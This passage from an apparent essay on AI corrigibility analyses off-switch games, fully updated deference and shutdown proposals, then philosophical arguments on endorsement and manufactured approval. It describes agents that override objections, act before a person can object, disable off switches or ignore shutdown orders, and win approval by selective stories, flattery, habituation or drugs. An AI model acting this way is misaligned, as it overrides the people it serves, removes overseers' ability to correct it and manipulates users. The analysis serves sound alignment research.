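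Neth shows that in the second hotel case, Rob does better to book without asking if Alice's answer misrepresents her preferences more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth explains that deferring can hurt, even though free information is supposed never to, because Rob also gives up the option of ignoring what Alice says. The agent that started at 95% can expect 8.5 if it listens and then decides for itself, but only 6.35 if it binds itself to her verdict. It loses nothing by listening, since it will act whatever she says, and Neth calls this kind of incentive to listen "cold comfort".

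### What the person hasn't seen

Even a person who never reasons badly can give an answer that the agent shouldn't follow. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a perfectly rational person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the agent doesn't. The agent knows which version the deletion code was written for, and she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

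| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff is then +1. The agent does better if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

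If the agent could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove the general result that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. That supports explaining first and acting afterwards, provided the explanation is short enough for her to take in. When it isn't, partial remedies such as giving her more information or allowing limited communication can lead the agent to defer less under the best policy, as Garber and colleagues show with constructed examples.

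### What it costs to be overruled

So far, being overruled has harmed the person only when the act was bad. Suppose that being overruled in itself harms her by an amount c, perhaps because she resents it or values running her own life. For the agent that started at 95%, going ahead over her objection is now worth 6.7 − c, so the agent should stop if c is more than about 6.7.

This assumes that she minds even if the act turns out well. Some people forgive an agent that proves right. If c applies only when the act is bad, the agent expects to impose it in 11% of cases, and c has to exceed about 61 before the agent should stop.

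Counting the harm of overriding an objection can also discourage the agent from asking. Acting unannounced is worth 8.5. If the agent asks first, it expects an objection 32% of the time, and it must then either override the objection, causing harm c, or give up the act. Asking is therefore worth 8.5 − 0.32c for values of c up to 6.7, which is always less than 8.5. An agent that counts only this harm does best to act before she can object. To prevent this, its designer must also count acting without asking her as a harm.

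### When the agent is wrong about the person

All these calculations assume that the agent's 95% is correct. Suppose it comes from a wrong model of the person, and acts of this kind are in fact good only 60% of the time. After an objection, the agent still expects +6.7 but gets −8.3 on average. It cannot detect the mistake from its calculation, because the 95% is an input to that calculation.

Over many decisions, the agent could notice that she objects more often than it expected, say 46 times in 100 instead of about 32. It might conclude that its plans are worse than it thought, but it could explain the extra objections equally well by supposing that she is wrong 46% of the time instead of 30%. Her judgement would then be hardly better than a coin flip, so the agent would have almost no reason to listen to her, and further objections would lead it to listen even less. A LessWrong post,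 *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, gives an example of the same mistake. An agent is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, and when you ask for chocolate, it decides that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes. To find out who is right, the agent needs evidence it can interpret without relying on its theory of her mistakes, such as how she feels about the outcome after living with it.

An agent can even be so confident about what a person wants that she has no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two Tetris shapes. The person wants the first shape, but the robot doesn't know this. At a certain point the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second allows a block either at the side or on top, so she puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she is building as she would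 alone, and calculates that someone who wanted the second shape would have made this move half the time. If it initially gave the first shape a probability of 30%, it now gives it 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%, which is still less than half, so it finishes the second shape. A block on top would have misled it further. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the second shape, no move of hers can stop it from building that shape.

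Their solution is a robot that assumes she is choosing her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then have put the block on top, where it would be unambiguous, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for one class of games a single move is enough, whatever the robot believed beforehand, and they confirm this in the block-building task. The result is encouraging for principals who know what they want, but it offers less to someone like Ruth, who disagrees with her agent about what she values and may be mistaken about that herself.

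### Orders and inferred preferences

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a longer relationship, in which a person gives a robot one order after another. The robot uses her orders to infer how much weight she gives to various features of an outcome. They define its obedience as the probability that it follows her order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects to produce by acting on the preferences it has inferred:

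Δ = E[R(what the robot does) − R(what she ordered)]

A robot that always obeys a person has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on her orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct and it acts on its average estimate of her preferences, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones available. The less rational she is, the more she eventually gains, but more slowly, because the robot learns less from erratic orders.

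This is close to a mathematical version of the argument from reliability, and it depends just as heavily on the agent being reliable. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models either included irrelevant features or lacked features the person cared about. The robots with extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had simply followed her orders. Those with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than simple obedience would have.

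Suppose Ruth's agent can represent money and closeness to her daughter but not loyalty to the shop her father founded. She orders it to turn down a buyer for the shop. Refusing makes no sense under any reasonable weighting of money and closeness, so the agent treats her order as a mistake and can't learn that loyalty is missing from its model. An agent with a richer model would at least consider that she might have meant it.

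Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect such omissions. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would have led it to take the same action. With one common method of inference, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot's model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot outperformed one without the check when features were missing and did equally well when none were.

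The test can't catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakes two acts for the same one. The person always orders the better act. The robot believes it has predicted her perfectly, so it passes the test and performs the worse act from then on. If the better act was to shut down, the robot will never shut down. Milli and colleagues themselves recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, but eventually decide on their own when to obey.

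### Fully updated deference

A good model of the person creates a different difficulty. For the agent that started at 60%, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8. Suppose the agent could first study her letters and past choices and learn for certain whether the act is good. Studying her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent prefers it. If it learns that the act is good, her objection can no longer change its mind, because no evidence lowers a probability of 100%.

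*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains how this became a dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI. An agent that has learned everything it expects to learn from a person has no further reason to defer to her, a problem called fully updated deference. Even an agent that is still learning may not defer. If it expects to understand her values tomorrow, it has a reason to stop her from switching it off today, since it couldn't use what it would have learned. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, but they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

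This is not a failure if the agent has learned the person's values correctly. It is then like the helper who knows where the diamond is, and by the person's own values it should hand over box B. The danger is that the agent may finish learning and still be wrong. The 2022 post describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. This AI has good reason to watch people closely, but it would use their protests only to learn which colour they prefer.

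Keeping the agent permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem. If its doubts concern something that no observation of the person could settle, it has no reason to consult her about them, and it acts on the average of the possibilities. If observing her could settle them, it has an incentive to observe her and settle them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a designer exaggerates that uncertainty, the agent becomes more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from.

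### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, under several models of imperfect human rationality, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, as the agent that started at 95% shows. So unless an agent separately values approval, a fallible person can expect it to defer only while it is uncertain, and it may stop deferring before it is certain.

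The cost c is the simplest such value. In the example, any c above 10 stops the agent however certain it is, because the act is never worth more than 10. But a c of 11 would not stop an act worth 1,000, so the protection fails when the agent thinks the stakes are highest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a stronger priority based on non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. No benefit could then justify ignoring her, but the agent would have to give up even an enormous benefit to avoid the slightest breach of that priority.

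In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask a person who can stop it. The off-switch game is a special case, but here the agent asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, and it needn't be unsure of the person's values. Ideally it learns to ask when the risk is high and act alone otherwise. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agent's reason to comply comes from its attitude to the person's request. Once she has asked it to shut down, an agent that cares about respecting her preferences has a reason to comply, even if it was previously indifferent between complying and dodging the order. Her request is therefore more than evidence about the act, because the agent now also wants to avoid ignoring her request.

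Adding such a value to the agent's other goals may not be enough. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet five standard criteria of corrigibility in every problem of a class where the agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward. Thornley's proposal, described in *The Veto Variable* (2026), relies on neither the reward nor the doubt. The agent would have no preference between courses of events of different lengths, and so would not care how long it keeps running.

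Carey shows why a designer might want a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's values. An agent chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, which makes the agent mistake the loss of 50 for a gain of 54. An agent with this fault always gambles. It can learn everything the person knows and still draw the wrong conclusion, and it ignores a shutdown order because it sees nothing to gain by obeying. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which outweighs anything she could gain in the others. If the designers instead hard-code the agent to shut down when she says so, her expected payoff is 0.9. But the rule applies only when she can give the order, so the faulty agent will still gamble if it finds a way to do so when she can't.

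A designer might add such a rule, or a cost like c, for two reasons. The first is to guard against errors in the agent's model, and this reason weakens as evidence accumulates that the model is right. The second is that the person may mind being overruled even when the agent is right. This reason is just as strong when the agent is certain, but it depends on how much the person minds, if at all.

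## Arguments that a good outcome must be endorsed

In the off-switch calculations, the principal's approval mattered for its own sake only through c, the harm that being overruled does to her. Some philosophers give approval a larger role, holding that an outcome is worth nothing to a person who doesn't endorse it. If they are right, an agent that expected +10 from a good act would have to count that value as 0 whenever it expected her never to approve, leaving no benefit to weigh against her objection.

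The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin is the best-known defender of this position. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) he distinguishes people's volitional interests in getting what they happen to want, such as sailing well, from their critical interests in what makes a life good, such as being close to their children. Someone who didn't want the things that make a life good would be making a mistake. Dworkin has little objection to volitional paternalism. A seat belt law protects people from injuries they already want to avoid, and the helper who hands Fred box B does much the same. But Dworkin objects to critical paternalism, which forces people into a life that somebody else thinks is better than the one they believe in.

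### A bonus or a condition

Suppose a state makes an unbeliever go to church and pray, and that prayer really is valuable. On what Dworkin calls the additive view, prayer improves the man's life even if he never sees its value, and endorsing it would improve his life further. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin accepts, prayer adds nothing to the value of the man's life if he thinks it worthless.

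Will Kymlicka uses the same example in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989). He argues that officials can make someone go to church and go through the motions of prayer, but they can't improve that person's life this way, because the person has to believe that praying has a point. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, quotes a later passage in which Kymlicka extends the point to whole lives, arguing that they improve only when people lead them by their own beliefs about value.

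Prayer is the best possible example for the constitutive view, because believing is part of praying. A man who moves his lips to avoid a fine is arguably not praying at all. A healthy heart, by contrast, does its owner good whatever he thinks of it. Dworkin also offers a harder case, a misanthrope who is loved by others but considers their love worthless, and judges that their love does not make his life much better. This judgement is less obviously right. If the misanthrope falls ill and a neighbour who loves him sits up with him for a week, he seems to have had something that an unloved misanthrope lacks.

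The choice between the two views determines whether critical paternalism can work. The following numbers are invented. They assume that reading Shakespeare is worth 10, that watching reality shows is worth 2, and that endorsement adds 5 to either:

| | Additive view | Constitutive view |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Shakespeare and endorses it | 15 | 15 |
| Reads Shakespeare under compulsion and never endorses it | 10 | 0 |
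| Watches reality shows and endorses it | 7 | 7 |

Sládeček reports that the philosopher Thomas Hurka argued against Kymlicka using the difference between two views of endorsement. On the additive view, endorsement increases an activity's value. This is plausible, but it allows an unendorsed activity to be worth more than an endorsed one. On the constitutive view, an activity without endorsement has no value. In one numerical example, taking away someone's television and making him read Shakespeare improves his life by 3 on the additive view and makes it worse by 7 on the constitutive view. The constitutive view would rule out paternalism, but Hurka thinks it absurd. Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, for example, were all dissatisfied with their extraordinary works.

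This objection is weaker than it looks, because the value of a book differs from the value of having written it. Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. The greatness of *The Trial* shows that Brod did its readers a favour by keeping it, but not that writing it made Kafka's life better for him. Still, a defender of the constitutive view has to say that any writing Kafka thought worthless added no more to his life than bad writing would have, which few admirers of the novel will find easy to accept.

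### Mistakes and changes of mind

In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003), T. M. Wilkinson argues that when people make certain kinds of important mistake, the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wants.

A Canadian case illustrates this dilemma. In 1979 Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash, carrying a card that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor, David Shulman, gave her transfusions anyway, and a judge later accepted that they may well have saved her life. She recovered and sued him. Suppose a similar patient lives for decades and loves those years, but never approves of the transfusion. If the endorsement constraint applies to every intervention, the transfusion did her no good, even though she treasures the years that followed.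 If the constraint applies only to what her life consists of, such as her work, friendships and faith, the transfusion was a means to things she endorses. In that case she benefited from it, and the constraint gives no reason against transfusing Witnesses by force.

A defender of Dworkin can reply that the Witness's life now also contains a broken commandment, which she does not endorse. That may be right about her, but it would be wrong about a patient who refuses blood because he believes that transfusions usually kill people. Wilkinson draws on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgements. A person means a basic judgement to hold in all conceivable circumstances, while a non-basic one depends on the facts. The frightened patient's refusal is plainly non-basic, and the Witness's is at least much closer to basic.

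So the constraint is most plausible when it applies only to a person's ends. An implementing agent would still be free to correct Fred's belief about the boxes and to tell Ruth that the bakery no longer keeps her family together. The constraint would forbid it only from counting an end the person rejects as a benefit.

Many convictions are also shallower than a Witness's. In *Liberalism and Paternalism*, Christopher Wolfe (1994) criticises Dworkin for concentrating on profound ethical convictions when people often hold convictions they have hardly reflected on. Sládeček likewise thinks it less serious to disregard a whim than a choice that someone has reasoned out and fitted into her plans. His example is a town council that provides running paths and subsidises a swimming pool. A man who would rather watch television cannot reasonably complain that the council has treated his preference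 unequally. But the council doesn't force him to exercise, so the example shows only that it may favour activities he doesn't endorse.

Wilkinson also argues that the constraint can't give sensible results when people change their minds about the value of their lives. He mentions Derek Parfit's example of poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse as they age. Suppose a poet is proud of her poems at 30 and despises them at 70. If only her latest opinion matters, her poems no longer count as having added anything to her life, because her taste has declined. If only a person's opinion at the time matters, a year abroad that a boy hated can never count as good for him, however much he treasures it as an adult. And if approval at any time is enough, coercion meets the constraint whenever the people coerced eventually come to approve of the result.

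Dworkin accepts part of that last result. He allows brief, educational coercion that people are likely to endorse afterwards, as when parents make a child practise an instrument. But he requires the endorsement to be genuine, which excludes approval produced by hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. Wolfe calls Dworkin's limits on later endorsement arbitrary. Augustine defended the Roman laws against the Donatists, a rival Christian church in North Africa, partly because many people whom fear had driven into the Catholic Church later said they were grateful. Dworkin would not accept their gratitude as genuine endorsement. He might use George Sher's test, which asks whether people's new convictions respond to reasons. But some of the converts might pass it, since fear of a fine may have first made them listen to Catholic arguments.

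In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin argues that what a patient with dementia believed while competent should govern her care, even if she now seems content with a life she would have despised. With the music pupil, however, he waits for the later opinion. Perhaps one principle covers both cases, namely that we should follow the opinion the person formed when best able to judge. But that principle already idealises the person slightly, which moves Dworkin away from relying on the approval of the person as they are.

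Dworkin's main argument for the endorsement constraint relies on integrity. In his sense, a person has ethical integrity if they live out of the conviction that their life is the right one for them. He thinks a life without this integrity can't be better for someone than a life with it. Wilkinson replies that integrity doesn't support Dworkin's opposition to paternalism, because in ordinary use integrity means keeping to one's convictions, and other people can't directly take that away. For example, Malette, a Jehovah's Witness, did not betray her faith when a doctor gave her a blood transfusion while she was unconscious.

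One of Dworkin's own examples raises a further problem for his appeal to integrity. A Jehovah's Witness who believes it is wrong to accept blood asks for a transfusion when facing death. Dworkin says that the man should get it, because his right of autonomy is a right to choose. But as Wilkinson points out, the man is choosing against his own critical interests. If integrity came first, his doctors should refuse him the blood.

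This reply refutes the argument from integrity, but not the constraint itself in cases where it is plausible without that argument, such as prayer. The objection about changes of mind is harder to answer, because anyone who says that a person must endorse an outcome has to say which of the person's opinions count. Every rule for choosing among them ignores something the person actually approved or disapproved of.

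### What could engage a person

A different argument starts from what it means for something to be good for a particular person. Railton writes in "Facts and Values" that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage him. A rock garden can be excellent by the standards of rock gardens even if it bores everyone, but it seems odd to say that a life would be excellent for Ruth if nothing could ever make her care about it. Philosophers call this position internalism about a person's good.

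This doesn't mean that Ruth must care about that life now. Railton's condition is that a person's good would attract him "at least if he were rational and aware". He needs a qualification like this because a severely depressed woman may care about nothing, including getting better, and recovery is still good for her. If something had to attract her in her current state to be good for her, nothing could be good for her until she had already improved.

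But if the improved person's response is what counts, the argument may no longer prevent alienation. Fred's remote future self, who is in a sense Fred, values the cheesecake highly and is engaged by it, but the present Fred is as estranged from it as ever.

Connie Rosati addresses this in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996). She proposes that something can be good for a person only if it meets two conditions:

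1. Under suitably improved conditions, and thinking about her actual situation as if she were about to step into it, she would care about that thing for her actual self.
2. The improved conditions are ones whose verdicts she would care about under "ordinary optimal conditions", in which she is awake, sober and calm and isn't overlooking information that she could easily get.

The second condition gives the actual person a limited say, because she must respect the adviser even if she dislikes the advice. Fred plans to murder Steve, but a calm Fred, who hopes to become someone who hates nobody, would care what a less hateful Fred thought, so the verdict against murder can matter to him. He might have no interest in the opinions of the being that craves cheesecake. Yudkowsky has a similar reservation. He could imagine turning the world over to a volition he didn't understand, but "would want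 there to be a comprehensible reason" for doing so.

This doesn't require Ruth to endorse the sale of the bakery. She may reject the plan today and still accept that what she would think after a year near her daughter is a good guide. But it does rule out some plans that an agent might derive from very deep idealisation. A devout woman might calmly regard any future self without faith as a lost soul whose wishes are no guide to anything. If so, Rosati's second condition implies that an outcome can't be good for her if only her selves without faith would want it for her. An opponent will say that if her faith is false, the condition protects her error. That is a real problem for the position, but the opponent then has to explain how an outcome can be good for her when every version of her that she would listen to rejects it.

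Internalism therefore supports a requirement on how the agent works out a person's values, but it gives much less support to a requirement that the person endorse the result. It also concerns only what could engage a person, so an outcome may meet both of Rosati's conditions and still never engage her.

### Speaking for the real self

Isaiah Berlin gives a political reason for requiring people's actual approval. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he describes how thinkers have divided the person into a rational, far-sighted higher self and a lower self of impulses and passing desires. They have then identified the higher self with something larger, such as a state, a class or a church. Anyone who claims to know what the higher self wants can then ignore people's expressed wishes and "bully, oppress, torture them in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves".

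Berlin grants that it may sometimes be justified to coerce people for their own good when they are too blind to see it. He objects to the further claim that, because they would choose this good if they were wiser, they have really chosen it already and are not being coerced. This claim confuses what people would choose if they were something they are not with what they do choose, which Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation". Yudkowsky's notation guards against the same confusion as long as people keep the asterisk, but an agent that has established that Ruth wants* to sell the bakery may be tempted to announce that she wants to sell it.

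Berlin's warning contains two dangers. The first is that rulers will lie or deceive themselves about what a person's real self wants, and a sufficiently accurate and honest agent would remove that danger. The second is impersonation, which means treating what the real self would choose as what the person has actually chosen. This is wrong however accurate the agent is. An agent that has read Ruth's values perfectly still coerces her if it changes the locks while she is out.

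Yudkowsky sees a hazard of this kind in his own theory. His rule for humans is that a friend may act only on what Fred would readily agree to, and that Fred's continued disagreement settles the matter. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He notes that society recognises dangerous exceptions, such as parents and children. But his proposed AI may act on wants that Fred would accept only after a long education, and his explanation of the difference, "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," is very brief.

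The case for the difference has to rest mostly on the reasons for the rule, which were that people are unreliable and like to meddle. Those reasons would not apply to a machine without these failings. In an example from Yudkowsky, a genie explains to Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral distinction between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet".

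The example shows that a powerful agent shouldn't always obey, but not that it may impose things. A genie that refuses a fatal wish leaves Fred's situation unchanged, while one that decides he would be happier as a mathematician and takes him to university changes it. An agent can also refuse without a theory of what Fred really wants. Yudkowsky says that he would not murder Steve for Fred, whatever Fred's volition was, because he needn't help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics.

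The people who build the machine could also reintroduce the human failings. They have to choose the extrapolation procedure, and a programmer who likes to improve others may choose one that removes desires he disapproves of. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers' choices may have an enormous effect. He wants the AI to be able to correct those choices, but it would look for mistakes using the procedure the programmers gave it.

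From Fred's perspective, moreover, a meddling politician and an accurate AI make the same claim, that they know what he wants better than he does. Yudkowsky's own safety rule is not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. If Fred may apply that rule, the AI's accuracy gives him a reason to accept its decisions only after he has seen evidence of that accuracy. An agent therefore can't answer his protest merely by being right, though this argument doesn't require him to endorse every outcome.

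The genie's power also complicates the comparison. A friend who misreads Fred brings him the wrong box, while a genie who misreads him may do something irreversible. "Different precautions" could therefore mean stricter ones, and Yudkowsky does include some. A young AI that finds people's wishes too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate is supposed to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down instead of guessing. But if Fred's idealised values are perfectly clear, his objection doesn't trigger this safeguard. Yudkowsky says that Fred's present decision still counts for something in the extrapolation, but his future self's predicted horror can outweigh it.

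### Consent that nobody gave

An agent that is about to override Ruth might say that she would consent if she knew what it knows. Dworkin also gave the standard reply to this kind of argument. In an essay on John Rawls, reprinted in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday he finds out that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't justify forcing him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

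In this story the hypothetical seller knows too little, whereas an implementing agent relies on what people would accept if they knew more. We can change the story to match. Suppose the owner turns down $100,000 because he thinks the painting is a Vermeer, when it is a forgery worth $50. If he knew, he would take the money. A buyer who knows all this is still not allowed to take the painting and leave a cheque. That the owner would agree if he knew is good evidence that the exchange would be excellent for him, but he has not actually agreed to it.

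David Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent, but he argues in "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017) that it can still matter. He distinguishes two values that people conflate under the name of autonomy: sovereignty, which is having final say over one's own life, and non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. Only actual consent can count as an exercise of sovereignty, but hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation, because what someone would agree to may show whether an action fits her commitments.

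An example with unconscious patients makes the distinction plausible. Suppose two people arrive at a hospital unconscious after a crash, both needing blood, and neither has stated their wishes or carries a card recording them. One would gladly accept a transfusion, while the other is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse. The transfusion would have the same physical benefit for both, but it still seems to matter which of them would consent, and a doctor who knew would have a reason to treat them differently.

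If an agent sold Ruth's bakery without asking her, she could complain first that the decision wasn't the agent's to make, and second that the life it has arranged isn't hers. The second complaint is weak if, on learning that the buyer will keep her staff, she would have agreed to the sale out of devotion to her family. Her hypothetical consent doesn't weaken the first complaint.

Enoch's argument also implies that hypothetical consent helps only when it comes from the person's own commitments. Fred's readiness to accept box B does, because he already wants the diamond. The consent Ruth would give after two hundred years of reflection might come from commitments she doesn't yet have and wouldn't recognise. It would then show that the plan suits the person she would become, but the present Ruth is the one who would lose a bakery. Hypothetical consent is therefore most useful when the idealisation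 is slight, but in those cases the agent can usually just ask, unless the person is unconscious or there is no time.

### A good outcome and a right to impose it

The court awarded Malette $20,000 for battery, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990. The judges could rule in her favor without deciding that dying would have been better for her.

In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned about two-thirds of Dax Cowart's body and left him blind. His doctors treated him for months while he demanded that they stop and let him die. He survived, became a lawyer, married and said that he was happy, but he maintained until his death in 2019 that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will. He could, without contradiction, approve of the life he had and deny that anyone had been entitled to force it on him.

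Either of two demands can support the endorsement requirement, and each needs its own argument. The first is that the outcome be good for the person. Prayer, and perhaps friendship, seems to be good for a person only if they actually endorse it. Most other goods require at most Rosati's condition, which is the approval of an improved self whose views the person would respect. The second demand is that the agent be entitled to bring the outcome about. This requires the person's permission or a strong enough reason to act without it, such as an emergency in which nobody can ask. An agent can be entitled to act even if the act does the person no good, like the helper who gives Fred the empty box he asked for.

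A person can permit an action without endorsing its result. Sládeček observes that a person may accept a state's support for certain values as justified without endorsing those values. Ruth could likewise authorise an agent to make a decision and then dislike what it decided. She could also love her new life and still want the agent that arranged it dismantled.

Whether someone is entitled to interfere depends on who they are and how they do it. Sládeček argues that pressure from a person's immediate social circle and coercion by the state are not equally legitimate, so Ruth's daughter may perhaps nag her about the bakery in ways that an official may not. He also describes a community that obstructs girls who want higher education, and some of the girls come to approve of the role it gives them. The state may offer them more options, show them the merits of other lives and press the community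 to change, but it may not penalise those who know the alternatives and still choose the traditional role. By the same reasoning, an agent that has no right to sell Ruth's bakery may tell her about the buyer and find her a flat to look at.

A lack of entitlement doesn't by itself show that an agent has failed to implement a person's values. An agent that sold the bakery behind Ruth's back might have served everything she values about her family and still have wronged her. If she also values making the final decision herself, as many people do, then the agent did worse at implementing her values too. The off-switch models can represent this as a larger c, which a large enough benefit will outweigh. They don't represent her right to decide, because a larger benefit doesn't give the agent the right to decide for her. Similarly, the buyer of the false Vermeer doesn't acquire a right to take it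 by leaving a bigger cheque, even if the owner would hardly mind.

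## Approval that the agent itself brings about

An agent would be entitled to sell Ruth's bakery if she gave it permission. To get that permission, it could look for a plan she already has reason to accept, or it could keep its current plan and influence her until she accepts it.

Because an agent can use the second method, a person's endorsement doesn't guarantee that the agent has succeeded, even when the person isn't mistaken in the way Fred was about the piece of glass. Ruth might know exactly what the agent has done with her life, think it over calmly and approve, and the agent might still have failed her because it changed what she cares about to get her approval. We can call approval manufactured endorsement when an agent produces it by changing the person in ways that have little to do with the merits of the outcome.

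Requiring endorsement can encourage an agent to engineer approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest explanation of the plan that suits Ruth best wins her approval 50% of the time, while a presentation designed to win her over succeeds 90% of the time for any plan. An agent that aims only at approval will use the presentation, and will then have no reason to prefer the plan that suits her best.

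### Four ways to win Ruth over

The agent could show Ruth stories of bakers who sold their shops and were happier, and leave out the bakers who missed theirs. Everything she read would be true, but her approval is worth little if she would withdraw it on hearing the rest. The agent is at fault because it chose the stories for their effect on her answer instead of their relevance to her decision. Leaving things out isn't wrong in itself, since no agent can tell her everything it knows.

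The agent could also flatter Ruth. If it keeps telling her that selling would show how much braver she is than her father, she may approve because she likes this picture of herself. But praise sometimes gives people accurate information. A woman who wrongly believes she is too timid to live anywhere new may need to hear that she isn't, and if she then approves, her approval is better founded than her refusal was.

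Habituation produces approval more slowly. The agent persuades Ruth to close the bakery on Mondays, then on Tuesdays, and so on. She accepts each change because it is small, and after two years she approves of a life without the bakery, which she would have refused if the agent had proposed it at the start. This case is hard to judge because people also get used to good things. A man with his first hearing aid may hate it for a month and then wonder how he managed without it.

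Finally, the agent could change Ruth's desires directly, perhaps with a drug that removes her attachment to the bakery. This seems the clearest case of spoiled approval, but changing a desire directly doesn't always spoil the approval that follows. A smoker who wishes she had never started might gladly take a pill that removed her craving, and few people would dismiss her later satisfaction as a product of the pill. She wanted to lose the craving before she took it, whereas Ruth never wanted to stop loving the bakery.

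So the method alone doesn't determine whether the approval counts. It helps to ask whether the person wanted beforehand to be changed in this way, and whether they would still approve if they fully understood how their approval came about. Ruth might well change her mind on learning that the agent had hidden half the stories. But the second check fails if the alteration is thorough enough. If Nadia were brainwashed into wanting only paperclips, she could hear the whole story and still be grateful.

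### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's desires have shifted to fit what he can get, through a process he neither notices nor controls. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as a Stoic might. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) applies to AI a related point from Amartya Sen, that preferences adapted to constrained circumstances may not reflect what people would ideally want.

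An agent could exploit this process without saying anything to Ruth, by letting the bakery fail through neglect and waiting for her to decide that she never liked getting up at four. Her contentment would be real, but it would be poor evidence that she is better off.

Elster suggests two ways to tell adaptation from a real change of mind. If Ruth knows she is free to reopen the shop and still doesn't want to, her preference can't be the result of having no choice. And if she has learned something about herself, her preference should survive a return to her old circumstances, which she could test by working in the shop for a month. Someone who has merely got used to city life, by contrast, will prefer the country again after moving back.

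These checks detect resignation well but can miss manipulation. The fox talks himself out of wanting the grapes, and nobody else needs him to be content. An agent can flatter Ruth while leaving the bakery open to her, which passes the test of freedom. A drug with permanent effects passes the test of reversibility, because she could go back to the bakery for a year without her old attachment returning.

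Dworkin handles these cases better because he refuses to count manipulated approval, and he gives a general reason in *Sovereign Virtue*. A change doesn't improve people's lives, even if they come to endorse it, when the methods used to achieve it made them less able to reflect on its merits. This condition explains why he allows compulsory music practice, which leaves the pupil a better judge of music. By the same condition, a drug wouldn't improve Ruth's life if it left her unable to see what the bakery ever meant to her.

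The condition has trouble with a subtler drug that removes Ruth's attachment to the bakery but leaves her memory and reasoning intact. She can still list every consideration in favour of keeping it, but they no longer move her. Dworkin could reply that appreciating the bakery's merits includes feeling their pull. That seems right about Ruth, but the smoker's pill also stops the smoker from feeling the pull of cigarettes. To condemn Ruth's drug and allow the smoker's pill, we again have to ask what each woman wanted before she took anything.

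### Which Bob to please

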